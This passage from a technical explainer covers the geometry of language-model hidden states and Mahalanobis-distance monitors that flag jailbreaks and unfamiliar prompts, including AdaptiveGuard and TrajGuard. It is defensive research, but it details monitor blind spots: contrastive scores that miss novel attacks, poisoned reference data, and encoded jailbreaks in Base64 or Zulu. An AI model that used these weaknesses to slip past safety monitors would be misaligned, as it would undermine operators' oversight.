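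Setting these few coordinates to zero made the models much worse at predicting the next token. Accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B, which has 36 outlier dimensions, and from 49.9% to 32.2% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing equally many random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

When Macocco and colleagues zeroed all but the outlier dimensions, Pythia-12B predicted 195 distinct tokens over the dataset, compared with 7,504 normally, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. For the tokens the 36 outliers favor most, they contributed about as much to the logits as the other 5,084 coordinates together. The outliers favor common words by default, and the other coordinates have to outweigh them for the model to predict a rarer word.

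Both kinds of anisotropy, the large shared mean and the stretched cloud, can be related to word frequency. The final-layer state can be written as u = μ + r, where μ is the mean over all contexts. The logits are then Wμ + Wr, and Wμ gives each token a bonus or penalty that is the same in every context. A model can use Wμ to store how common each word is. A coordinate that is always large and of one sign adds to the shared mean, and in the earlier example a single coordinate equal to 95 could supply all of it. If the coordinate also varies with the frequency of the next word, it stretches the cloud as well.

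This pattern doesn't hold for every model. Removing the outliers barely affected OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, where their effects on the logits seem to cancel out. The 12-billion-parameter StableLM model lost accuracy but predicted fewer distinct tokens rather than more. Outlier dimensions also differ from "massive activations", which are far more extreme, appear only at particular tokens and mostly occur in middle layers. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layer.

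These explanations only partly conflict, since attention could create an offset in a network's middle layers that the final normalization then removes or reuses. But for the last layer, the token-frequency explanation has the best support. Macocco and colleagues changed the states and observed the effect on the output, while most of the evidence for the alternatives is correlational or comes from other layers.

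### Effective rank through training

The distribution of final-layer states changes shape as a model learns, even while its prediction error falls steadily. Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank of last-layer, last-token states through the training of OLMo 2 and Pythia models. The effective rank collapsed during the first steps, when the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold as the models learned short word sequences, and later shrank again as variance concentrated along the dominant axes. Most of the improvement on factual questions came during this later contraction.

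A toy model with one linear layer and a softmax output reproduced all three phases, but only when some tokens were more common than others and the state had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. When all tokens were equally common, the late contraction disappeared. Uneven token frequency therefore also helps explain how the cloud's shape changes over time, at least in the toy model.

The training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant move the effective rank in different directions. In Tülu 3.1, a family built on Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues found that it rose when the model learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), rose again when the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. That last stage also narrowed the range of solutions the model tried. On competition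 mathematics problems, the resulting model beat its predecessor when each had 16 attempts but lost when each had 256.

Ordinary model updates can also cause such shifts, which limits their use as a warning sign. Effective rank is also calculated over a set of samples, and Li and colleagues estimate that it requires roughly 10,000. A monitor's operator could use it to detect that one month's traffic differs from the previous month's, but not to identify which conversation to read.

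### Cosine scores in a monitor

A real change can barely move a raw cosine score. For example, the cloud described earlier has a mean of length 95. If a batch of unusual conversations shifts that mean by 10 at right angles to its original direction, the mean's squared length grows from 9,025 to 9,125, and the average cosine within the batch rises only from 0.900 to 0.901. If the monitor first subtracts a stored mean computed from ordinary traffic, the average cosine in the new batch is 100/1,100, or about 0.09, compared with about zero for ordinary traffic. The centering identity doesn't apply to the new batch because the stored mean comes from other data.

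Subtracting a mean doesn't correct stretching. The few longest axes still dominate both cosine and ordinary distance, and they don't necessarily hold the useful information. Li and colleagues found that removing the top 10 axes from the states of OLMo-2-7B lowered its accuracy on science questions from 97.0% to 96.6%, while keeping only those 10 lowered it to 15.5%. In a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, Holmström and colleagues found that most of the information about which language a sentence was in lay outside the top two axes. One response is to rescale each direction by its normal variation, as Mahalanobis distance does.

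Even a well-constructed measure of anisotropy can change with harmless properties of the text. In *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, Sun and Hsieh (2024) read hidden states at the same tokens each time while shuffling the preceding text, taken from public-domain books, in larger and larger windows. Shuffling disrupts the text's regularities, so a standard compression program can shrink it less. The average cosine rose as the preceding text became less compressible, both in transformers and in models with other architectures, though the effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-70B. Unshuffled books, grouped by how well they compressed, showed a similar trend. Sun and Hsieh read the states just after the attention step or its equivalent, not at the end of the final block, so the size of the effect may differ in final-layer states.

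A jailbreak prompt padded with random characters might therefore raise the average cosine, but so might a harmless prompt containing a list of product codes. Word frequency creates the same ambiguity. In most of the models that Macocco and colleagues tested, the largest coordinates of the final-layer state vary with how common the predicted token is. A conversation about organic chemistry uses many rare tokens, so it could shift those coordinates whether the user is doing homework or trying to make a poison. To attribute a shift to misbehavior, a test must compare jailbreaks with harmless texts that have similar next-token frequencies and compressibility, rather than with everyday chat.

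## Whether final-layer states follow a Gaussian distribution

A distance monitor needs a description of where normal states lie. Feng and colleagues used a multivariate normal distribution, also called a multivariate Gaussian. If that describes the states well, a textbook formula gives the distance that only 1% of safe conversations exceed. If it doesn't, the formula can be badly wrong. Researchers often call hidden states "roughly Gaussian", but they use the phrase for three different claims:

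- Within-vector normality: the thousands of coordinates of one state, collected in a histogram, form a bell curve.
- Per-coordinate normality: the values of one coordinate over many inputs form a bell curve.
- Joint normality: whole states follow a multivariate normal distribution, so every weighted sum of their coordinates forms a bell curve over inputs.

Only joint normality justifies the formula. It implies per-coordinate normality, because a single coordinate is itself a weighted sum, but the reverse doesn't hold.

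Within-vector normality is neither necessary nor sufficient for joint normality. Suppose a model produces only two states, v and −v, and the coordinates of v form a bell curve. Every state then passes a within-vector test, but each coordinate takes only two values across all inputs, so the states are not jointly normal. Conversely, suppose a state has 1,000 coordinates that vary independently and normally with variance 1, and one has a mean of 95 while the rest have a mean of 0. These states are jointly normal, but the coordinates of any one state don't form a bell curve, because one of them is about 95 times the typical size of the rest.

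### What the published tests measured

The most formal of these tests checks whether the coordinates of a single state are normally distributed. *The Geometry of BERT* (Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione, 2025) applied the Lilliefors test to a BERT model fine-tuned to identify coronavirus variants from viral RNA. The test measures the largest gap between a sample's cumulative distribution and that of a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. For the 768 coordinates of one state, a gap above 0.032 counts as evidence against normality. In layers 2, 3 and 6, most token vectors stayed below that value just after the first normalization.

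Bonino and colleagues also added up the output vectors of all tokens in a sequence. These sums failed the test in layers 1 to 4 and passed in layers 5 to 12, with a gap of 0.015 in the last layer. A sum of vectors is their average multiplied by the number of tokens, so the last-layer result describes the coordinates of one average vector and doesn't measure how states vary between inputs.

By contrast, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found much heavier tails than a normal distribution's in language models they had trained. They measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for one with heavier tails. The kurtosis across the components of each vector, averaged over all layers and all tokens after the first, was 78 in a GPT-2-style model with 60 million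 parameters and 352 in one with 1.4 billion. A few outlier dimensions produced these high values.

This is strong evidence against within-vector normality, but not against joint normality. For example, each state in the jointly normal cloud with one coordinate near 95 has a kurtosis of about 800 across its coordinates.

Kaul and colleagues also show that kurtosis depends heavily on the choice of axes. If one coordinate dominates a vector, the kurtosis grows with the vector's width, but a rotation that spreads the dominant component evenly over all coordinates lowers it to 3. They applied this in an optimizer that rotates the gradients during training. Together with a small change to attention, it lowered the kurtosis of their two largest GPT-2-style models to about 3 without making their predictions worse. Rotating a jointly normal distribution always gives another jointly normal distribution,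 so a statistic that changes this much under rotation can't test for joint normality.

Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025) make the assumption closest to the one behind a distance monitor. Their method, *Expected Attention*, shrinks a model's memory of earlier tokens by predicting which ones later tokens will attend to. They plotted histograms of hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B and described them as approximately Gaussian with a few heavy-tailed outliers. Their main example shows layers 16 and 20 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They then assumed joint normality, which gives a simple formula for the average attention that a stored token will receive.

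A histogram is one-dimensional, so it can't establish joint normality. Devoto and colleagues report a strong correlation between predicted and actual attention, but their method only has to rank the stored tokens, and a ranking can be good even if the assumed distribution is wrong.

When all the coordinates of many states are pooled into one histogram, heavier-tailed distributions fit the values better than a normal distribution does in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to about 1 billion parameters. The best fit is most often the logistic distribution, whose kurtosis is 4.2. In the last layer of Pythia-160m, the pooled values form two symmetric humps.

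Neither pattern rules out joint normality. If half the coordinates have variance 1 and the other half variance 4, all with mean zero, the pooled kurtosis is

3 × (average of variance²) / (average variance)² = 3 × 8.5 / 6.25 = 4.1

That is close to the logistic value, even if the states are jointly normal. Two humps can appear in the same way if half the coordinates have a positive mean and the other half have a negative mean.

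### A test of joint normality

The Cramér–Wold theorem provides a way to test joint normality. It states that the distribution of a random vector is fully determined by the distributions of its projections onto all possible directions. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, use a version of it to train image encoders whose outputs follow a standard Gaussian. A similar procedure could test a language model's final-layer states:

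1. Estimate the mean and covariance on one sample of states. Use them to center and rescale a second sample, so that jointly normal states would have mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction.
2. Draw a random direction a of length 1 and compute the projection a·x of each state x.
3. Compare these projections with a standard normal distribution.
4. Repeat for many directions and look for the largest discrepancy.

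For the comparison in step 3, Balestriero and LeCun recommend the Epps–Pulley test. It uses the characteristic function, which for N projected values z_1, ..., z_N is the average of exp(i t z_j), where i is the square root of −1. For a standard normal distribution this function is exp(−t²/2). The test statistic is

EP = N ∫ |average of exp(i t z_j) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

where w(t) is a weight that fades for large t. The characteristic function determines the whole distribution. A test based on a few moments, such as kurtosis, is weaker because different distributions can share those moments.

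Balestriero and LeCun illustrate the need to test many directions with an X-shaped distribution. One way to construct it is to draw x from a standard normal distribution and set y to x or −x with a coin flip. Both coordinates are then normal and uncorrelated, but every point lies on one of two diagonal lines. A test along either axis detects no departure from normality. Along a diagonal, half of the points project to exactly zero, so the test statistic rises sharply.

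A monitor that assumed joint normality here would raise too many false alarms. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point is x² + y² = 2x². This distance exceeds 9.21 for 3.2% of points in the X, compared with 1% if the two coordinates were jointly normal.

This kind of flaw is much harder to find in thousands of dimensions. Suppose the X occupies two of 1,024 coordinates and the rest are normal. On average, a random direction has 2/1,024 of its squared length in those two coordinates, so the projection onto it looks almost perfectly normal. Balestriero and LeCun could still correct such a cloud using 10 random directions at a time, but they drew new directions at every optimization step. A single test of a model's states should therefore include deliberately chosen directions, such as the cloud's longest axes and its outlier dimensions.

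Differences between rows of the unembedding matrix are also good directions to test. Projecting a normalized state onto such a difference gives the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities. If the states are jointly normal, every such log ratio must be normally distributed over contexts, and anyone with the output probabilities can check this. The log ratio of "is" to "are" seems unlikely to be normally distributed, because grammar strongly favors one or the other at many positions.

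### The sphere

States taken after the final normalization lie on a stretched sphere, so they can't be exactly jointly Gaussian. A Gaussian model can still approximate them well, because in high dimensions an evenly spread Gaussian cloud also lies very close to a sphere.

To see why, take d independent standard normal coordinates. The squared length is the sum of their squares, each of which has mean 1 and variance 2. The squared length therefore has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), and the length itself is about √d. A small change in the squared length changes the length by that amount divided by 2√d, so the standard deviation of the length is about

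√(2d) / (2√d) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

The length of a standard Gaussian vector varies by about the same amount whatever its dimension d. That amount is about half the typical length in two dimensions, but only about 1% of it in 4,096 dimensions, where the typical length is 64.

*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that final-layer states at the last token had lengths of around 140 in Llama-3.1-8B and around 300 to 330 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The paper relates the narrow range of lengths within each model to RMSNorm, which implies that the states were measured after the final normalization. If all of RMSNorm's learned weights were 1, the lengths would be about 64 and 60, so the weights make the states about twice as long in the Llama model and five times as long in the Qwen model.

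These lengths are consistent with both a sphere and an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same variance in every direction. If the states of Qwen-2.5-7B followed an isotropic Gaussian in 3,584 dimensions with an average length of 315, their lengths would have a standard deviation of 3.7, and nearly all would fall between 304 and 326. The reported range is about that narrow. Park and colleagues discard the length and model each class of answers, truthful or hallucinated, with a von Mises–Fisher distribution. This is the spherical counterpart of an isotropic Gaussian, and its density falls as the angle from the class's mean direction grows.

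The sphere is a bigger problem for a Gaussian description if the cloud is stretched. In a centered Gaussian cloud with variance 9,000 along one axis and 1 along each of 999 others, the squared length has a mean of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 12,700. Some states would be many times as long as others, which can't happen after normalization. A large shared mean reduces the conflict, because adding the same long vector to every state makes their lengths more similar. An operator can check how much this matters for a particular model by simulating Gaussian states with the measured mean and covariance and comparing their lengths with those of the real states.

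### A mixture of next tokens

Final-layer states might also form separate groups, one for each next token. In image classifiers, the states of all images in a class contract toward a single point late in training, an effect called neural collapse. If the same happened in a language model for each next token, the states would form thousands of tight clusters, and a single Gaussian would describe them poorly.

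Abrahao measured how far 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families are from such a collapse. The states came from Wikipedia text, one layer below the last. Abrahao grouped them by the token that actually came next, then sorted the tokens into 10 categories according to their average states. The total variance splits exactly into three parts:

| Source of variance | 13 models | GPT-2 XL |
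|---|---|---|
| States with the same next token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Different tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different categories | 4–12% | 28% |

Most of the variation is therefore among states that precede the same token, so the groups are not tightly clustered. Abrahao does not report how the variation is divided at the final layer, and the last block and the normalization could change the proportions.

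Final-layer states that precede the same token can differ because the other tokens that could have come next depend on the context. "Cup" can follow both "She poured the milk into the" and "The captain lifted the", but the likely alternatives are "glass" in the first case and "trophy" in the second. The two next-token distributions differ, so the final-layer states must differ too.

Abrahao also proves a lower limit on this kind of variation for pairs of tokens. Let q be the model's probability of "cup" given that the next token is either "cup" or "glass", and let q̄ be its average over contexts. Let I be the mutual information between the context and the choice, which measures how much the context reveals about which of the two comes next. Then

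variance of (logit of "cup" − logit of "glass") ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I

If q is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the rest, then q̄ = 0.5 and I = 0.37, so the variance of the gap between the logits must be at least 1.5. Here it is 4.8, because the gap is either 2.2 or −2.2. If all the states were identical, the gap would be constant and the context would provide no information (I = 0). The inequality held for all 286 token pairs that Abrahao tested, with a median variance 21 times the required minimum.

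The large share of variance within tokens still doesn't make the cloud Gaussian. The shares are totals over all directions, and a few directions could contain most of the differences between groups. Take two equally common groups, each normal with the same variance, and let b be the share of variance between them along some direction. The kurtosis along that direction is

3 − 2b²

When b is 0.1, the kurtosis is 2.98, and the two groups blend into what looks like one bell curve. When b is 0.99, the kurtosis is 1.04, and the groups form two separate humps. A state halfway between the humps is then extremely unusual, but it lies at the overall mean, so its Mahalanobis distance along that direction is zero, which would normally indicate a typical state.

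Abrahao's comparison with Gaussian data suggests that much of the apparent grouping comes from the data being stretched more in some directions than in others. By one measure of compactness, the token categories scored 20 to 31 times as high as randomly shuffled ones. Random Gaussian points with the same covariance, which contain no information about language, scored 12 to 25 times as high. Across all the comparisons, the real data scored only 1.1 to 1.75 times as high as the Gaussian data. This probably understates the real grouping, because the groups themselves contribute to the covariance used to generate the Gaussian points.

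A monitor could account for groups by measuring the distance to a group's center instead of the overall mean. Abrahao built such a detector for unfamiliar documents in an earlier version of the paper. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 because unfamiliar documents contained more tokens that had no precomputed distance and received a default score. Only about 500 common tokens had precomputed distances, and when Abrahao scored only those tokens, the AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.45.

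### Setting the threshold

The calculation for the sphere also gives the Gaussian prediction for Mahalanobis distances. If the states are jointly normal and the true mean and covariance are known, rescaling turns each state into d independent standard normal coordinates, and the Mahalanobis distance is the length of the result. In 3,584 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 9B, the distances average 59.9 with a standard deviation of 0.71. The threshold for a 1% FPR is

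59.9 + 2.33 × 0.71 ≈ 61.5

For an FPR of 0.005%, it is 62.6. An ordinary state and a one-in-20,000 oddity are therefore less than 3 units apart.

Because the range is so narrow, a small departure from joint normality can make the threshold unusable. Suppose the distances still average 59.9 and are roughly normal, but their standard deviation is 3, or 5% of the average. A threshold of 61.5 would then flag about 29% of safe conversations.

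An average near 59.9 is no reassurance. On the sample used to estimate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the average squared distance always equals the number of dimensions:

average of (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) = trace(Σ⁻¹ Σ) = d

This holds for data of any shape, so only the spread of the distances is evidence about normality. For example, distances from 50 to 100 in 3,584 dimensions would run from 14 standard deviations below the Gaussian average to 57 above it. The same range would be hard to interpret if we didn't know the model's width, since 50 is the typical distance in 2,500 dimensions and 100 is typical in 10,000. Mixing familiar and unfamiliar conversations would also widen the range.

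The formula can fail even for jointly normal states, because in practice the covariance is an estimate. Suppose an operator estimates it from 35,840 safe states, or ten per dimension. The estimate partly fits random variation in that sample, so the distances of new safe states average 63.1 instead of 59.9, and a threshold of 61.5 flags about 98% of them.

The Mahalanobis distance can still rank states well when they don't follow a Gaussian distribution. In some heavy-tailed distributions, the density falls steadily as the distance grows, so ranking states by distance is the same as ranking them by rarity. A monitor can then have a high AUROC even if the threshold derived from a Gaussian is useless. Well-separated groups of states are a bigger problem, because a very unusual state can lie between the groups, near the overall mean, and so have a small distance.

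The threshold should therefore come from held-out data, as it does for Feng and colleagues. Their benchmark, MOOD, includes 2,160 safe test conversations from the same distribution as the training data. Setting the threshold this way works for any distribution, because the score of a new safe conversation from the same source as the held-out ones is equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs. If the threshold is the 21st-highest of 2,160 scores, the chance of a false alarm is 21/2,161, or just under 1%.

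The main drawback is that very low error rates require a lot of data. At an FPR of 0.005%, an operator would need 20,000 safe conversations to expect one false alarm, and several hundred thousand to estimate the rate with reasonable precision. The threshold also applies only to traffic like the held-out data and to the model that produced the states. In Abrahao's measurements of Pythia checkpoints, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15% to 21% early in training, fell to between 5% and 7%, and then partly recovered in most model sizes. An operator should therefore collect new states and reset the threshold after a model update.

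## Mahalanobis distance as a measure of abnormality

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applied Mahalanobis distance to the internal features of image classifiers to find unfamiliar and manipulated images. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy et al., 2021) applied it to the internal features of transformers that sort users' requests by intent, to find unfamiliar requests. Most distance monitors that researchers now build for language models are variations on these two designs.

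### Rescaling each direction

For a state x, a reference mean μ and a reference covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The formula is easier to read along the principal axes of the reference data. If y_i is the displacement of x from the mean along axis i, and λ_i is the variance of the reference data along that axis, then

d² = y_1²/λ_1 + y_2²/λ_2 + ... + y_D²/λ_D

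Dividing y_i² by λ_i gives the square of the displacement in standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore the ordinary Euclidean distance after each principal direction is rescaled so that the reference data have variance 1 along it.

Suppose a two-dimensional cloud of points is centered on the origin, with variance 100 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical axis. The point (10, 0) is one standard deviation from the center, so its Mahalanobis distance is √(100/100) = 1. The point (0, 5) is five standard deviations from the center, so its Mahalanobis distance is √(25/1) = 5. The point (10, 0) is twice as far from the center as (0, 5) in Euclidean distance, but only a fifth as far in Mahalanobis distance.

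### Why the smallest directions count most

Over the reference data, each term y_i²/λ_i averages 1, whatever the variance along that axis. In a state with 4,096 coordinates, the squared distance therefore averages 4,096, and the ten longest axes contribute an average of 10 to it, even if they hold most of the variance. A displacement of a given size adds more to the squared distance along an axis with less variance. In the two-dimensional example, moving one unit from the center adds 0.01 to the squared distance if the move is horizontal and 1 if it is vertical.

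*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) tested the distance on an image classifier that sorts pictures into ten classes. It used the distance, computed from the classifier's 512 final features, to detect photographs of house numbers, which were not in the classifier's training data. The nine axes with the most variance gave an AUROC of 0.881, while the other 503 gave 0.941, slightly better than all 512 together. Yet those nine axes were enough to classify the familiar images with 94.1% accuracy, and the other 503 managed only 20.5%. So the distance worked mainly because of directions that the classifier barely needs, along which familiar images hardly vary and unfamiliar ones do.

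The same weighting amplifies harmless changes. If an unusual file format shifts a state slightly in a direction where ordinary conversations hardly vary, the distance can rise more than it would for a large shift in a direction where they vary widely. The low-variance directions also may not carry a useful signal in a particular model. Podolskiy and colleagues found that unfamiliar requests stood out in these directions of RoBERTa, a transformer text encoder, only after they had fine-tuned it to sort requests into 150 intents. Without fine-tuning, familiar and unfamiliar requests looked almost the same. Guard models are also trained to sort text, but text generators aren't, so this result supports distance monitors on guard models more than on generators.

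Image models also differ in which directions work best for Mahalanobis detection. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) found that one vision transformer did best with mainly its low-variance directions, while some models needed only a few of their highest-variance directions and others needed nearly all directions. They conclude that Mahalanobis detection is not universally reliable.

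The rescaling also does not help when an unfamiliar input closely resembles a familiar one. The fine-tuned RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.984 on one set of requests, but it accepted requests to read a friend's text message as familiar because sending text messages was one of the known intents.

### Estimating the mean and covariance

An operator first chooses reference data, which define what counts as normal. The data should come from the same model, layer and token position that the monitor will read. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for robot control models that fits a separate mean and covariance for each output position, using the features just before the last linear layer, and takes the largest distance over all positions. This worked better than pooling the positions, perhaps because normal features differ between positions.

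Bad examples in the reference data can make similar ones harder to detect later. Suppose states from harmless conversations have variance 1 along some axis, and 1% of the reference conversations are jailbreaks that lie 20 units out. These jailbreaks raise the estimated variance to about 5, so another one like them lies only about 9 standard deviations out instead of 20.

The choice of layer also matters. Lee and colleagues tested a ResNet image classifier on unfamiliar photographs of house numbers, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images. The distance at the final features flagged 54.5% of the house-number photographs, while a weighted sum of distances from all layers flagged 91.5%.

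The next step is to compute the mean. Lee and colleagues computed one mean per image class and scored each image by its distance to the nearest mean. Chat traffic has no obvious set of classes, but the lack of classes may not matter much. Kamoi and Kobayashi got the same AUROC of 0.939 with a single mean for all images, and Podolskiy and colleagues found that a single mean held up better when they had less reference data.

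The covariance is much harder to estimate. For 4,096 coordinates, it contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. With 1,000 reference states, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 3,097 directions, so Σ has no inverse and the distance can't be computed. Some software substitutes a pseudo-inverse, which ignores those directions, so the monitor runs without an error message but can't detect movement in three quarters of the space.

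Having more samples than dimensions avoids division by zero, but the estimates of small variances can still be far off. For a Gaussian cloud whose true variance is 1 in every direction, random matrix theory gives the size of the error. With twice as many samples as dimensions, the smallest estimated variance is about 0.09, so the distance overweights movement in that direction by a factor of about 12. With ten times as many samples as dimensions, the factor is still about 2. The score therefore depends most on the directions whose weights are least reliable.

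For models that use LayerNorm, more data can't fully solve the problem. LayerNorm's mean subtraction confines the normalized states to a hyperplane, so the variance perpendicular to it is exactly zero. RMSNorm doesn't cause this because it doesn't subtract the mean.

One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance toward a simpler matrix. The simplest form adds a constant c to the variance along every axis, so each term becomes y_i²/(λ_i + c). Seligmann and colleagues add a very small constant, mainly to keep the inverse numerically stable. A large one changes what the monitor measures. In the two-dimensional example, the squared distances of (10, 0) and (0, 5) become

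100/(100 + c) and 25/(1 + c)

These are equal at c = 32. For larger c, (10, 0) is the more distant point, as it is by ordinary distance. More shrinkage gradually moves the score from Mahalanobis distance toward ordinary distance, and the operator has to decide how much to apply.

Another option is a diagonal covariance, which keeps the variance of each coordinate and discards all correlations. It requires only 4,096 numbers and corrects for outlier dimensions, but it can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. For example, if two coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the full Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the point (2, 2), which follows the correlation, and 8.9 for (2, −2), which violates it. With a diagonal covariance, the distance is 2.8 for both.

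An operator can also project the states onto their leading principal components and compute the distance there. With 64 components, the covariance matrix has only 2,080 distinct entries, which the operator can estimate well from a few thousand samples. However, projection removes the low-variance directions that Kamoi and Kobayashi found most useful for detecting unfamiliar images. Projection makes more sense if the operator already knows what kind of misbehavior to look for and has checked that it shows up in the leading components.

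### Distance from one reference or between two

A one-class monitor needs only harmless reference data and scores a state by its distance d_B from that data. A contrastive monitor also fits a mean and covariance to malicious examples and computes the state's distance d_M from them. Its score is d_B² − d_M² or d_B − d_M, so a state scores high if it is closer to the malicious data than to the harmless data.

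If both sets share one covariance matrix, the quadratic terms cancel:

d_B² − d_M² = 2(μ_M − μ_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + constant

The contrastive score is linear in x, so the contrastive monitor is a linear probe with weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ_M − μ_B). Like any linear probe, it cannot detect changes orthogonal to its weights. Suppose that, after rescaling, the harmless mean is at (0, 0) and the malicious mean is at (4, 0). A state at (0, 10) has a one-class distance of 10, which is extremely unusual in two dimensions, but its contrastive score is 100 − 116 = −16, the same as that of the harmless mean. The contrastive monitor therefore avoids a false alarm if the state comes from a conversation about an obscure hobby, but misses an attack if the state comes from a new kind of attack.

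With a separate covariance for each set, the score can again respond to unfamiliar states, but the response can be misleading. Suppose both sets have the same mean along some axis, with variance 1 for harmless states and 4 for malicious ones. A state y units from that mean along the axis then scores y² − y²/4 = 3y²/4, which grows without limit. Because the malicious examples varied more along this axis, the monitor labels any state far enough out as malicious, even if neither set contains anything like it.

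There is some evidence that contrasting malicious examples with harmless ones helps detect jailbreaks. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes a contrastive Mahalanobis detector for vision-language models that outperformed JailDAM, a one-class detector. But the two detectors differ in more than their use of malicious examples. JailDAM doesn't use Mahalanobis distance. It trains a network to compress and reconstruct harmless inputs, then flags any input the network reconstructs badly.

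Relative Mahalanobis distance needs no malicious data. It is the distance to the nearest class minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the reference data. The subtraction reduces the influence of variation that all classes share. Janiak and colleagues found that the method improved detection for most image models, especially those without fine-tuning on the reference images. Because the method requires classes, it is easier to apply to a guard model than to a text generator.

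### When vectors differ in length

A state's length alone can change its Mahalanobis distance. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that differences in feature length were a major source of detection errors in image models. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, feature lengths varied far more than they would if each class were Gaussian with a shared covariance. Images with longer features had larger distances, whether or not the images were familiar. Plain single-color images, which should be easy to detect, often went undetected because their features were short.

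Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length, both when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring a new image. In tests on 44 models with five sets of unfamiliar images, this improved average detection for 41 models. At a 5% false positive rate, average recall rose from 57.5% to 65.1%. For SwinV2-B on a carefully cleaned set of unfamiliar images, it rose from 41.8% to 68.7%. The division also made the features closer to Gaussian and the class variances more similar.

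Whether this result matters for language models depends on where the monitor reads the state. Before the final normalization, a state's length partly reflects the model's confidence, so a distance monitor there could flag a passage mostly because the model's next-token prediction is unusually uncertain. The image results suggest that dividing the state by its length is worth trying there, though they don't establish that it would help.

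The final normalization already removes most of the variation in feature length. The lengths that Park and colleagues reported for Qwen-2.5-7B vary by only about 5% on either side of the middle, so dividing by length again should change little. The closest evidence comes from two vision transformers, which were among the three exceptions in the 44 models. Their training method had already given them regular feature lengths, and dividing by length lowered their recall at 5% FPR by 2.6 and 2.9 percentage points.

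Averaging over tokens makes the vector lengths unequal again, because the average of two normalized states that point in different directions is shorter than either of them. Averages over few tokens also vary more than averages over many. If token states varied independently, the average of a 4-token reply would typically lie five times as far from the mean as that of a 100-token reply. Real token states are correlated, which weakens the effect, but a monitor that uses averages could still flag a text because of its unusual length rather than its content.

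Full normalization isn't always best, even for image models. Janiak and colleagues divided each feature vector by its length raised to a power. A power of 0 leaves the vectors unchanged, and a power of 1 makes all their lengths equal. The best power varied with the model and the dataset.

### Flagging unfamiliar prompts in a guard model

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds a distance monitor to a guard model that screens prompts before they reach a chatbot. The guard model is GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts written in plain language. The monitor averages a prompt's token states from the second-to-last layer, then computes the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the mean of the safe prompts and to the mean of the unsafe ones, using a shared covariance. It flags the prompt as unfamiliar if both distances exceed a threshold.

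Because the monitor uses the smaller distance, an unsafe prompt that resembles the unsafe training examples counts as normal, and the guard model's ordinary classifier has to catch it. The distance is meant to flag prompts that resemble neither group, such as jailbreaks that encode a request in Base64 or translate it into Zulu.

Yang and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,050 jailbreak prompts from ten kinds of attack and 954 plain-language prompts, 640 of them unsafe. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of distances in the training data. The monitor flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct.

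These figures imply about 33 false alarms among the 954 plain-language prompts, an FPR of about 3.5% rather than the 1% one might expect from the threshold. The rate is probably higher because Yang and colleagues set the threshold using the same prompts they used to fit the network and the covariance, so new prompts tend to have larger distances. If one conversation in 10,000 on a service is a jailbreak, a monitor with these error rates would raise about 360 false alarms for each jailbreak it caught.

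During fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues also used 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another dataset to teach the model to separate ordinary prompts from unusual ones. The guard model had therefore already been trained on jailbreaks, though the specific test attacks may have been new to it. Prompt length may also explain part of the monitor's success, since it averages over tokens and the ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters, while some jailbreak templates run to several paragraphs. Testing the monitor on long, harmless prompts, and on harmless questions in Base64 or Zulu, would help separate these explanations.

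The system updates the guard model using prompts that the monitor flags. In the update experiments, Yang and colleagues used only jailbreaks that the monitor had correctly flagged. A deployed system would also flag harmless prompts, and unless someone checked the labels, the guard model could learn to block them.

### Following the distance during generation

In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compute a contrastive distance inside the model that writes the answer. They found that jailbreak prompts often look harmless at the last prompt token, but that the model's states move toward the malicious reference data as it writes. This took more than 37 tokens on average in Llama-2-7B-Chat but happened almost at once in Vicuna-7B.

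Their monitor, TrajGuard, reads eight layers selected for each model, not just the last one. Liu and colleagues chose these layers using a separate set of jailbreaks. The monitor then works as follows:

1. For each layer, fit one mean and covariance to 8,000 harmless instructions and another to 10,000 malicious ones. Use shrinkage, and first project the states onto 64 principal components.
2. During generation, average the states of the last three tokens and subtract the distance to the malicious data from the distance to the harmless data.
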